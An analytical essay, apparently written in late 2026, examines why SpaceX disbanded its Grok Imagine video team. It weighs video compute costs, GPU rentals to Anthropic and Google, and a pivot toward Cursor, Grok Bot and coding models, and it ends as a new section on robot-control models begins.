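Commercial services have already made some of these savings. Coignion and colleagues estimated how much from energy figures other researchers had published for two commercial models. By their calculation, ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 used about 28% of the energy that an unoptimised research model would need, and Google's Veo 3 used about 8%. They estimated that the average video in 2026 takes 24.4 watt-hours of GPU energy, which an H100 at full power uses in about two minutes. If clips last between five and eight seconds, that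 is 16 to 25 GPU-seconds per second of video, close to the four-pass estimate.

At 14 GPU-seconds, a five-second clip would use about 50,000 joules, as much as two dozen reasoning answers from Qwen 3 32B, or an afternoon of asking a chatbot hard questions. Language models are becoming more efficient too, but they have no direct equivalent to distillation to a few steps, so video has had more room to improve.

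People who think video generation uses too much computing power can answer that companies put these savings into longer and sharper clips, which users ask for once each clip takes less computing power. In the main scenario by Coignion and colleagues, longer clips and higher resolution would by themselves increase the energy used by the average video 21-fold by 2030. Better chips and software reduce that to about ninefold. The growth rates are their assumptions, and they assume that software improves slowly, by about 10% a year, which looks pessimistic next to the results from 2025 and 2026. But Grok Imagine's clips did become both longer and sharper within a year, as in their scenario.

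### How many GPUs Grok Imagine needed

Whether video generation used too much of SpaceX's computing power depends on how many clips people made and how many GPUs the company had. Coignion and colleagues estimate that the world's text-to-video services needed about 72,600 H100s in 2026, including chips used for training and chips idle between requests. They estimate that Grok Imagine made about 3.8 billion videos a year, more than half of the total. Its proportional share of the chips would be about 38,500.

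That is a small share of SpaceX's GPUs. In September, Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that the additions would bring the company's total to nearly 1.44 million, so it must have had around 780,000 already. Grok Imagine would have needed about 5% of those 780,000, or less than 3% of the 1.44 million. All the world's text-to-video services together would need no more than a tenth of the GPUs SpaceX had in September.

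The estimate could be too low. xAI claimed 1.245 billion videos in 30 days, a rate of about 15 billion a year, which is four times the number Coignion and colleagues use. They count "single-output equivalents", which suggests they assumed each request produced four versions. If every version took the full amount of computation, Grok Imagine would have needed more than 100,000 H100s, equal to about one in seven of SpaceX's GPUs in September. SpaceX also rents many of its chips to other companies, so the tool's share of the rest would be larger. But many of SpaceX's GPUs are faster than H100s, and usage may have fallen after xAI limited the tool to subscribers in March.

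High computing costs fit the limits on access in March and the slow arrival of 1080p, but they are a weaker explanation for the November layoffs, because SpaceX was then close to doubling its number of GPUs in a few months. There could still have been a shortage if other projects could have used all the new chips, but the cause would be the value of those projects rather than the cost of video.

What SpaceX cut doesn't fit this view very well either, because the company kept paying for every clip that users made. Coignion and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the sector's electricity use to generating videos and one-third to training. If SpaceX's costs were divided the same way, it cut the smaller share. The training share is their least certain number, because they estimated it from small open models, and the true share at a company developing several large models in a year may be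 much higher. In that case, the layoffs could have freed a lot of GPUs.

Yet if the cost of each clip had been the main problem, SpaceX would have needed its video engineers even more, because distillation and sparse attention both require further training and careful testing for each new model. A handful of people who keep the servers running are unlikely to do that work. Management could also have lowered the bill immediately by limiting the number or length of clips each subscriber could make. Laying off the developers makes more sense if SpaceX had decided that its GPUs could earn more from other work than from even a much cheaper video model.

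## The view that the chips earn more when rented to other AI companies

By November 2026 SpaceX was renting GPUs to its competitors. Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had agreed to pay it a combined total of about $4 billion a month once all the promised chips were running. People who explain the layoffs this way argue that every GPU SpaceX keeps for its own use now has to earn at least as much as renting it out would, and that Grok Imagine's GPUs didn't.

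Even if the tool had the positive gross margin that Musk claimed in March, its chips could have earned more when rented to another company. Suppose a GPU costs $2 an hour to run and earns $3 making videos. The margin is positive, but if another company would pay $5 for the same hour, SpaceX gives up $2 by keeping the chip.

### Musk's messages to the engineers

Much of the evidence comes from the New York Times article of 23 November about what Musk had been telling his AI staff. *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes him as writing that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks". Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing AI models. Revenue per GPU is the money a company takes in over some period divided by the number of chips it used, so a model can top every ranking, as Grok Imagine did several times,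 and still do badly on Musk's measure.

IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026) is the fullest account of the article outside the Times. It reports that Musk posted figures in a group chat of several hundred AI engineers to show that SpaceX was behind its rivals in AI development. He also made some of them report there every week on their work to justify their use of expensive GPUs. The Times saw internal messages showing that he briefly renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" in August. He called wasting GPUs a betrayal of the team and grounds for dismissal. Ehsan writes that SpaceX did not comment on the report.

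The retellings differ on whether Musk himself concluded that renting out the chips earns more. IT之家 and Ehsan say he did. Kitson attributes only the worry about falling behind to Musk, and writes that this "suggests" renting is more lucrative.

The second half of his message about revenue fits this view less well. If a company can't pay for its GPUs, he wrote, "you either go bankrupt or you become a computer rental company". He then told the engineers to "move the needle on revenue". Musk was describing renting as what happens to an AI company that fails, and telling the people who build Grok how to avoid it. The name he gave the chat also reads as a taunt. So the messages are good evidence that he judged projects by what their chips earned, but they don't show that he wanted to rent out the chips instead.

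The Information's *How SpaceX's AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Musk had embraced the rental business after initial reluctance, and that SpaceX held talks over the summer about leasing computing capacity to Microsoft.

### What Anthropic and Google agreed to pay

The contracts are much better documented than the messages because SpaceX and Anthropic both had to describe them to investors before selling shares. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter, compared the two companies' filings.

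On 6 May, Anthropic announced the first deal, to rent all of Colossus 1, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. By the time SpaceX published its final prospectus on 12 June, the deal had grown to about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2 nearby. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the chips online. After three months, either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

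The two companies then amended the deal, and the new terms appeared in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October and amended on 2 November. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. It expected to have all the capacity by December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on, almost two and a half times the June fee. There are now two main agreements. Either side can still end them with 90 days' notice, but can't give that notice until January 2027 for the first and March 2027 for the second, so the earliest possible exits are early April and the end of May 2027.

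Google's contract is smaller. Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026), which cites SpaceX's filing. In return, Google gets about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and the CPUs, memory and other equipment they need, according to Asianet Newsable. After 31 December 2026, either side can end the contract by giving 90 days' notice. If SpaceX couldn't deliver all the GPUs by the end of September, Google could end the contract after a one-month grace period or accept fewer GPUs for a lower fee, crypto.news reported.

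### The rent on one GPU

These terms allow a rough estimate of what a rented GPU earns. An average month has 730 hours, so

rent per GPU-hour = monthly fee ÷ (number of GPUs × 730)

| Contract terms | Monthly fee | GPUs | Rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | 325,000 | $5.27 |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | $3.1 billion | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Google, as filed in June 2026 | $920 million | 110,000 | $11.46 |
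| Google, with the fee reported by the Times | $800 million | 110,000 | $9.96 |

The last row probably combines numbers that don't belong together. Ehsan and Kitson both write that the Times put Google's payments at about $800 million a month, but the 110,000 GPUs come from the June filing, where the fee is $920 million. Google may have received fewer chips than planned and paid less for them. If the fee fell in proportion, $800 million would pay for about 96,000 GPUs, and the rent would still be $11.46 per GPU per hour. Alternatively, the Times's sources may have been referring to an early month at a reduced rate. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) still gave the fee as $920 million on 28 November, so $11.46 is the safer figure.

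Google's rent per GPU is more than twice Anthropic's in June. Differences in the chips may explain much of the gap. Colossus 1 contains older H100s and H200s as well as newer GB200s, and SpaceX hasn't disclosed which data centre or chips Google will use. The two prices may also include different amounts of networking, storage and support. They are best treated as a range, from about $46,000 to $100,000 a year per GPU.

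The same range can be used to estimate how many GPUs Anthropic now rents. At Anthropic's June price, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 806,000 GPUs, and at Google's price, about 371,000. SpaceX expected to have nearly 1.44 million by the end of the year, so a single competitor could be using from a quarter to more than half of them.

### How much of SpaceX's revenue is rent

Several articles about the layoffs overstate the rental business. According to the summary of Udinmwen's article, SpaceX makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. The Times had reported only that the AI unit produces more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and the unit has other income.

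SpaceX took in $14.575 billion in the third quarter, including $7.56 billion, or 52%, from its Super Intelligence segment. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) breaks down the segment's revenue using the company's filing. X's advertising brought in $538 million, and the other $7.022 billion came from "solutions and infrastructure", which combines rentals with products such as Grok and Cursor. Rentals therefore made up at most 48% of SpaceX's revenue.

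The filing also supports a rough minimum estimate of rental revenue. One client, which SpaceX calls Customer B, supplied 34.5% of revenue in the quarter, or about $5.03 billion. Cape Fear Advisors says Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B is Anthropic. The amount is consistent with that, since it averages $1.68 billion a month, which is between the June fee and the October fee. If Bloomberg is right and the money was for computing power, rentals made up between 35% and 48% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter.

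The claim may soon become true. At the full fees, Anthropic and Google would together pay about $12.1 billion a quarter. If the rest of SpaceX's revenue stayed at its autumn level, rent would make up about 56% of the total in early 2027. In the second quarter, cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the AI segment's $2.56 billion in revenue, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The segment's revenue then nearly tripled in three months. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that the rental business also helped SpaceX reach that profit.

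These results support Musk's complaint about his own products. Without Customer B, solutions and infrastructure earned about $2 billion in the quarter. At Anthropic's June price, Customer B's payments would cover about 436,000 GPUs, leaving around 344,000 of the roughly 780,000 that SpaceX seems to have had in September. The remaining chips earned roughly $2.60 an hour each, half of what Anthropic paid. The figure for Grok's products alone must be lower, because the $2 billion includes Cursor's sales and any early payments from Google. But SpaceX installed some of the chips partway through the quarter, and many were training models that had not yet earned anything.

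Musk's measure leaves out that last kind of value, because a GPU that trains next year's model earns nothing today. A company that ranked its chips strictly by current revenue would stop training. The measure also leaves out costs. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on equipment and buildings for the AI segment in the third quarter, more than twice the segment's revenue. High rent is necessary to justify that spending, but it doesn't by itself make the segment profitable.

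### Where Grok Imagine's chips went

No report shows that Grok Imagine's GPUs went to Anthropic, Google or any other customer. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), for instance, notes only that SpaceX was expanding its data centre business while scaling back AI projects.

Laying off staff and freeing the chips are separate savings, and the chips are worth far more. Based on Coignion and colleagues' figures, Grok Imagine seems to have needed about 38,500 H100s. At Anthropic's June price, they would rent for around $148 million a month. Even if each of the 60 people cost SpaceX $1 million a year, dismissing them would save only $5 million a month.

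But SpaceX couldn't have earned most of that $148 million while the tool stayed open. If about a third of the chips were for training, ending development would have freed some 13,000, worth roughly $49 million a month, which is still ten times the payroll. This suggests that SpaceX may first have decided to give the team fewer GPUs and then found that it had little work for 60 video engineers. The Times reported that the team's share of computing power shrank before SpaceX disbanded the team.

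Chips are not perfectly interchangeable, however. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs constantly exchange results, so a slow connection or a slower type of chip can hold up all the others. Serving is less affected because one GPU or a small group can handle a request alone. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that Anthropic wanted the capacity mainly for serving. SpaceX moved its own training to Colossus 2.

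The evidence weakens the idea that tenants pushed out SpaceX's own projects, at least in the spring. In its prospectus, SpaceX described the Anthropic deal as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity". In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), it also told investors that it could support its own products while renting out "select" capacity, and that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. Grok Imagine released its best video models in the months after Anthropic began renting capacity.

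By the autumn SpaceX had less spare computing capacity. The October terms committed it to deliver far more computing power to Anthropic by December, only weeks after the layoffs. It was also having trouble getting enough new hardware, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000* (2026). The deadline and possible shortage would have given SpaceX good reason to look for chips it already owned. But it planned to add about 660,000 GPUs before the end of the year. Imagine's 13,000 were only 2% of that, so they could hardly have determined whether SpaceX met its commitments.

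How much rent the chips would have earned depends on where they were. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Musk wrote on 28 November that rents were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters. He sells large clusters, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, 13,000 GPUs in one building would be worth much more to a customer than the same number scattered between other projects.

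The chips are at least as likely to have gone to SpaceX's own models as to tenants. The company moved the engineers from Digital Optimus to Grok's core features and, according to reports of 13 November, was giving priority to coding tools and Grok Bot. If it had wanted only to free chips for tenants, it would have had little reason to move engineers to Grok. Rent could still have influenced the decision if Musk used it as the standard for comparing his projects. Grok Imagine would then have lost its chips to another SpaceX team that was expected to earn more with them, and no tenant would have had to be involved.

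### How long the rent will last

Analysts who like the rental business point out that it doesn't depend on Grok. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues that Anthropic's willingness to rent from a direct competitor proves the data centres are valuable whatever models SpaceX builds. It calculates that they would pay for themselves in 2.2 months, even at twice the cost SpaceX had disclosed. That is hard to believe, because 2.2 months' rent at $1.25 billion a month is $2.75 billion, or about $12,500 for each GPU in Colossus 1, and an H100 alone usually costs about twice that. The disclosed cost probably left out much of the hardware. The general argument doesn't depend on such a short payback, since the rent would still be a large and steady income if it took two or three years to cover the cost.

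The steadiness of the rental income depends on the contracts' exit clauses. SiliconANGLE reported that SpaceX's agreements from the second quarter carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales. The original Anthropic and Google deals would bring in about $75 billion if they ran to full term. The contracted figure is probably lower because accountants count only payments that customers can't cancel. Ehsan considers the customers' ability to cancel, together with the dependence on just two of them, the main weakness of the business. He adds that their rent helps pay for the models that keep SpaceX behind.

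Musk wrote that he had asked for the short notice period because "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. On 29 May, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, asked SpaceX about filing the Anthropic agreements in full. SpaceX answered on 1 June that it wasn't substantially dependent on them, Cape Fear Advisors found. SpaceX said that if Anthropic left, other customers would quickly take the capacity, or it would use the capacity for its own models. The claim about dependence looks weaker now that a single customer supplies a third of SpaceX's revenue, but the claim about demand has held up so far. Musk said in late November that Google wanted more computing power, Kowalski reported.

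Anthropic also has reason to stay with SpaceX for a while. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) concludes from the amended prospectus that Anthropic could leave before the long-term capacity meant to replace SpaceX's chips arrives. Anthropic's firm commitments to other suppliers rise from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028, so its need for SpaceX should be greatest in the next year and may shrink after that.

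Other analysts doubt that overall demand for AI computing will keep up. According to EconoTimes, Craig Moffett of the research firm MoffettNathanson argued in October that businesses outside the technology sector will eventually have to pay for the boom, and SpaceX's filing doesn't show how much of its AI revenue comes from them. The research company Gartner estimates that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue by 2030 but will get at most $3.6 trillion from AI. SpaceX is exposed to such a shortfall because it has arranged $40 billion of financing for AI hardware and plans to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas. Musk has warned smaller rental companies about their debts.

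Those risks matter for judging the layoffs because a lease is easier to reverse than the loss of a team. If rents fell or Anthropic left in the spring of 2027, SpaceX could have several hundred thousand GPUs back within months. That would be plenty for video, but rebuilding a team that could train a leading video model would probably take much longer than the 90 days' notice.

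## The view that coding tools and agents should come first

Another explanation for the layoffs is that SpaceX had fallen behind in coding tools and agents, a more important market. Businesses pay for AI that writes software or does office work, and an AI company can also use a good coding model to build its next model faster. Supporters of this view think a company in SpaceX's position should put its people and GPUs into coding tools and agents first, even if its video model is among the best in the world.

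The point about speed depends on how researchers build AI models. Much of their work is programming. They write the code for an experiment, run it, find out why it failed and try again. A model that can do some of these steps lets the same staff run more experiments, and the results may make the next model better at programming. A better video model doesn't help researchers in the same way. A company with a weaker coding model loses time in every round of experiments, so it can fall further behind even if it has as many GPUs as its rivals.

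Coding also suits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Software can score a program by running tests, but it can't reliably measure whether a video is funny or convincing.

xAI's own staff didn't rely on Grok for this work. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who used AI to write code often chose Anthropic's Claude, as Pearl notes.

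### The purchase of Cursor

Cursor makes a program that developers use to write software with AI. SpaceX announced a partnership with the company in April 2026 that included an option to buy it, and completed the $60 billion purchase around 15 August.

Musk spoke to all of Cursor's staff for the first time around the same time. Pearl retells The Information's account of the meeting, based on five unnamed insiders. Musk reportedly said that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their markets, that his AI company had fallen behind, and that he wasn't used to losing. He praised Anthropic and presented Cursor as the way to catch up. He also predicted that AI would become too advanced for people to control, and said SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. The account is second-hand, but it fits the messages he sent his engineers about their lack of competitiveness.

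Cursor contributed $608 million to SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Companies normally count an acquired business's sales only from the day the purchase closes, so this probably covers about six and a half weeks, a rate of roughly $4.7 billion a year. SpaceX paid nearly 13 times that annual rate for Cursor. The $608 million was 4% of SpaceX's revenue, but about 30% of the roughly $2 billion in revenue that the AI segment's solutions and infrastructure business got from customers other than its largest.

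Cursor's sales are good evidence that businesses pay for coding tools, but weaker evidence of demand for Grok, because Cursor's customers can also choose models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Cursor pays those companies when customers use their models, so some of the $608 million went to SpaceX's competitors.

Tesla engineers on the Digital Optimus project had been teaching Grok to do office work. SpaceX also cut that project back and moved them to the main Grok model, according to Faisal's retelling of the New York Times article.

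### How Grok Bot works

Grok Bot is a joint product of SpaceX and Cursor, according to Long Yue (龙玥) in *马斯克押注AI代理赛道，SpaceX AI推出Grok Bot，对标Anthropic与OpenAI*. A test version came out on 11 August. Customers create one or more agents, called Bots, and send them work by text message.

Suppose an office manager asks a Bot to process the week's invoices. The Bot works on a computer in the cloud with a browser, a command line and its own file storage, so it can continue after the manager closes her laptop. Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot* explains that the Bot connects directly to other programs where it can and otherwise operates them through the screen, as a person would. The Bot signs in to the email account, finds the invoices and enters them in the accounting software. It asks the manager when a step needs her approval. She can also do the job once while the Bot watches, and it will save the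 steps as a routine to repeat on request or on a schedule.

Several Bots can work on a larger job at once. SpaceXAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), describes one Bot that reproduces a software bug, files a report and passes the repair to a second Bot. Some employees use one Bot to manage the others.

All the Bots on an account share one computer, including its files, passwords and signed-in browser sessions. A Bot that only needs the calendar can therefore reach the customer's bank account if another Bot has signed in to it. SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps* warns customers not to put a password or file on the computer if any of their Bots shouldn't have it.

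### Price, users and results

At launch, only subscribers to three expensive plans could use Grok Bot, and VentureBeat's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot turns agents into persistent digital coworkers* gave a price of $120 a month. SpaceX extended it to cheaper plans two weeks later and to large businesses in early September. It now comes with every paid individual Cursor plan and individual SuperGrok subscriptions. Each subscription includes a weekly usage allowance, and some customers can pay for more, according to SpaceXSI's help pages.

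SpaceX sells Grok Bot as part of these plans, so Grok Bot's revenue is hard to separate from that of Cursor and Grok. In October the company introduced a single subscription covering Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium.

The launch announcement doesn't say how many people use Grok Bot, and its only evidence of quality is stories and quotations from employees. A salesman named Bennett says he is two to three times as efficient because the Bot works without him "verifying and reviewing". If he doesn't check its work, he might not notice its mistakes.

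SpaceX later published two examples with more detail, which SpaceXSI (2026) summarises on its news page. In one, Grok Bot examined the company's contracts and spending and found more than $100,000 in savings, about as much as renting out one or two GPUs brings in over a year. In the other, the customer support department took on many more products without hiring anyone. Both are plausible uses of an agent, but the company chose the examples and measured the results itself.

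### Grok's coding models and their rivals

SpaceX released its first coding agent, Grok Build, in May. It then released three general models in less than 11 weeks: Grok 4.5 on 8 July, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. Grok 4.5 was the first model SpaceX trained with Cursor, according to Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. SpaceX trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026).

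Grok 4.7 has a larger base model than Grok 4.6, and SpaceX gave it more reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours. The table shows the company's own results from *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, 2026). Scores are percentages, and prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (software engineering) | 46.3 | 40.4 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
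| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 71.0 | 65.2 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long command-line tasks) | 38.0 | 20.3 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
| Price of input | $2 | $2 | $4 | $10 |
| Price of output | $6 | $6 | $20 | $50 |

The models are nearly level on DeepSWE. Fable 5.1 is well ahead on Terminal-Bench, which matters more for agents because its tasks are longer. It also leads on CursorBench, even though SpaceX owns Cursor, which helped train Grok. Grok's main advantage is its price. Its output price is 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 12% of Fable 5.1's. However, a cheap model can lose some of that advantage if it needs more tokens or attempts to finish a task.

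SpaceXAI could have compared Grok with a stronger OpenAI model on coding. The same announcement uses the newer GPT-6 Astra for the office work comparison, but GPT-5.6 Sol for coding. It gives no scores for Google's models, so it doesn't show whether Grok is ahead of them or behind. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since September. Grok 4.7 was still the newest text model in SpaceXAI's *Release Notes* (2026) on 13 November, the day the layoffs became public.

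Grok did better on office work. On GDPval, which tests tasks from professions such as law and nursing, it scored 1,695 points against 1,735 for Fable 5.1 and 1,542 for GPT-6 Astra. The scores are Elo ratings, so Fable's 40-point lead means it would win about 56% of comparisons with Grok. SpaceX also trained Grok 4.7 to work with Grok Bot's software, so these results are encouraging for the product. But they don't measure the whole agent, which can still fail because it clicks the wrong button or can't sign in.

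In August a weekly news programme from the technology publisher O'Reilly described the earlier version, Grok 4.6, as closing the gap with the best coding models, at a price low enough that some teams were switching to it.

On 7 October, 16 days after the release of Grok 4.7, Musk announced that Grok Bot would use whichever model was best for each task, including his competitor Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno. He didn't say which tasks would go to which model (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). According to SpaceXSI, customers pay the same price per token when a task goes to Claude. Anthropic may process some of these requests on GPUs that it rents from SpaceX.

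This was probably good for Grok Bot's customers. But it also means SpaceX didn't think its own model was the best for every job, and it weakens the argument that an agent company has to build all its own models.

### Agents that make videos

General agents can now make some videos themselves, which gives SpaceX another possible reason to do without a separate video product. An agent can write a program that sets the position, colour and movement of everything on the screen, and ordinary software then draws the frames. Agents can also operate professional editing and 3D programs.

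Hu Jingjie (2026), in *AI视频生成没有「终局」*, gives the example of a promotional video for a start-up that cost about $2 to make. A user described the video to Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote the code, found the material, added a voice and animation, and assembled the film. At the price developers paid in February, $2 would have bought about 29 seconds of video from Grok Imagine. Hu doesn't give the promotional video's length or say whether the $2 includes failed attempts, so it isn't clear which method was cheaper.

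The agent has a clearer advantage when the customer wants changes. If the customer changes its logo or a number in a chart, the agent edits a few lines of code and the rest of the video stays the same. A diffusion model usually has to generate the shot again, and the new version may differ in ways the customer didn't request.

Hu also describes an experiment by a video maker, Nate Herk, who gave GPT-6 Astra one open-ended instruction to make a YouTube video about its own release. The agent did the work of a producer, researching the subject, writing a script and editing the video, but it needed other models for the cloned voice and artificial presenter.

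This way of making videos works best for moving graphics, explanations and simple games. Hu writes that its strength is editing rather than realism. It can't replace a diffusion model for lifelike people, natural movement or complicated scenes, because an agent would have to describe every fold of cloth and splash of water in code or build it in a 3D program. It also isn't much use for animating a family photograph, a typical use of Grok Imagine.

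Grok 4.7 can read images but produces only text, so an agent built on it needs another model to make a realistic picture or video. Agents could therefore replace the app people use to make videos, but they would still need a video model. Musk's plan to use Midjourney would fit this, since SpaceX could rent such a model instead of making one.

### Whether the team's people or chips moved to coding

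The Information reported that SpaceX laid off about 60 of the video team's staff. If coding had needed them, SpaceX would have had good reason to move them instead. It had just reassigned the Digital Optimus engineers, so it could move people between projects. Its AI group had also lost more than 50 researchers and engineers in the spring, and Pearl reports that 45 people left Cursor between April and August, although Cursor's total staff had grown.

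Training a video model takes many of the same skills as training a coding model, such as preparing huge amounts of data and keeping thousands of GPUs working together. Managers may have thought the video engineers knew too little about coding agents, or may have offered some of them other jobs that they refused, though no report mentions such offers.

It is more plausible that the chips moved. TMTPost (钛媒体) reported a shift in resources, which could have meant GPUs, money or people. Grok Imagine may have needed roughly 13,000 H100s for training. Those would help a coding team, but only about as much as 6,000 of the GB300s that SpaceX used for Grok 4.5, which are more than twice as fast.

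SpaceX's change of direction also began long before November. The company released Grok Build, three coding models and Grok Bot while the video team was still there. Its news page had 20 posts between 11 August and 14 October. Eight were mainly about Grok Bot and none were about Grok Imagine, even though the video agent came out in September. Announcements are a crude measure of priorities, but these fit a gradual move away from video better than a sudden decision in November.

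### SpaceX's chances of catching up

Grok's Terminal-Bench score rose quickly, from 20.3% to 38.0% in the 40 days between Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7. Cursor gives SpaceX a large group of developers to sell to, and possibly data from their work. According to the help pages, Grok Bot customers can opt out of training, which suggests that SpaceX can use data from those who don't.

But its rivals are improving too, and Grok Bot has strong competition. Constantin notes that Meta's agent, Muse, reportedly passed 3 million weekly users. Privacy concerns could limit the whole market for personal agents. Some early users have deleted theirs, and one who kept Grok Bot told Business Insider he hadn't connected it to his email. An agent without email access can't do many of the office jobs SpaceX advertises.

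SpaceX's low prices may attract customers, but they make it harder to raise revenue per GPU, the measure Musk has told his engineers to improve. Grok 4.7 brings in less than an eighth as much revenue per output token as Fable 5.1, so it would have to produce many more tokens per GPU to make up the difference. It may well do so if it is a smaller model, but neither company has published the figures needed to check.

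Even at $1 million each, a year's pay for 60 people would be one-thousandth of what SpaceX paid for Cursor and less than five days of Cursor's sales, although sales aren't profit. SpaceX could easily have afforded both teams, so if coding was the reason for the layoffs, the company was probably short of GPUs or management's attention rather than money for salaries.

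## The view that SpaceX still needs a video team

Some people expect SpaceX to need video engineers again, and think it would have been easier to keep the ones it had. They argue that video research is useful for much more than Grok Imagine. Agents have to read screens and pictures, robots have to predict what will happen when they move something, and a popular image tool gives people a reason to pay for Grok.

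### What agents share with a video generator

Grok Bot operates many programs through the screen, so it has to find the right button, read a chart and detect when a page has finished loading. Models that understand images and models that generate them learn from much the same material, huge collections of pictures and clips paired with descriptions. A generator produces the clip from the description, while a model that understands video does the reverse.

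Much of the work goes into preparing these pairs. Engineers have to remove duplicates and damaged clips, and they usually use a model that already understands video to write the descriptions. The better this model understands video, the better the generator's training data. The generator can in turn help train this model by making artificial examples of things that are rare in real footage.

xAI hired people on the assumption that these jobs belong together. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff*, an advertisement for the team that trained Grok Imagine's models, lists understanding, planning by agents and world simulation among the duties, next to generation and editing. In another advertisement, xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Image Generation*, the company argued that pictures often convey information better than words, and that Grok should learn to decide when to make one. Companies have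 reason to make a job sound broad, so these texts may describe ambitions more than daily work. But they make it plausible that some of the 60 people SpaceX laid off had also been improving Grok's ability to read images.

OpenAI is the obvious counterexample. It gave up Sora, and its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes its newer model as the state of the art in using computers and browsers. A company can evidently build a very good screen-reading agent without selling a video generator.

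However, OpenAI kept researchers whom SpaceX might have let go. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (Song Sihang 宋思杭, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May that its research on simulating the world had grown into a robotics team. OpenAI broke up that team, also in November, but moved its researchers into the main research group. Its example is therefore much better support for closing a video product than for dismissing the people who know how to build one.

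### Video models that train and test robots

A video generator has to predict how things move, or its clips look wrong. If it can also take a robot's actions into account, it becomes a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after each action. That matters because robot data is scarce. Recording a robot doing a physical task takes time and breaks equipment, while the internet already has an enormous amount of video of people handling objects.

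Runway, a company that sells video generators to film-makers and advertisers, argues for this route most openly. When it introduced its world model GWM-1, the company wrote that language models alone won't solve robotics, because a machine has to learn from its mistakes and can do that much faster in simulation. Runway built the robot version of GWM-1 on the same technology as its video generator.

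Runway's *Accelerating robot policy evaluation* describes an experiment with this model to find out how closely a policy's success in simulation matches its success in reality. A policy is the software that turns what a robot sees into movements. Runway took eight policies from RoboArena, a benchmark with results from real robots that all use the same type of arm. It gave each policy the starting view from a real trial. The policy chose an action, the world model generated what the camera would see next, and this repeated until the attempt was over. Human graders then judged the attempts.

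Runway shows two of the generated attempts, both with the same outcome as the real ones. In one, the arm puts a red cube in a green bowl. In the other, it fails to move a water bottle off a chair. The failure is more interesting because people mostly film themselves doing things successfully, so a model that has learned from internet video could easily show every attempt working, which would make it useless for testing. But two examples chosen by the company that sells the model are weak evidence of how often it is right.

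Researchers at Harvard use video for planning instead. The Kempner Institute's *Large Video Planner* describes a model that takes a picture and an instruction, such as to pull off a piece of tape, and generates a video of a person's hand doing it. Other software then converts the hand's movements into movements for a robot's hand. Harvard's Yilun Du and his team trained their model on internet video, according to the Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination*. This lets a robot attempt tasks for which nobody has collected robot data.

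This work is close to Musk's other businesses, since Tesla is developing the humanoid robot Optimus and self-driving cars. But Tesla is a separate company with its own AI staff. In October 2025, its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, described a model that generates camera views in response to a car's movements, and said the approach also worked for Optimus. SpaceX's video team could have helped with that research, but Tesla doesn't depend on the team.

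### General models that control robots directly

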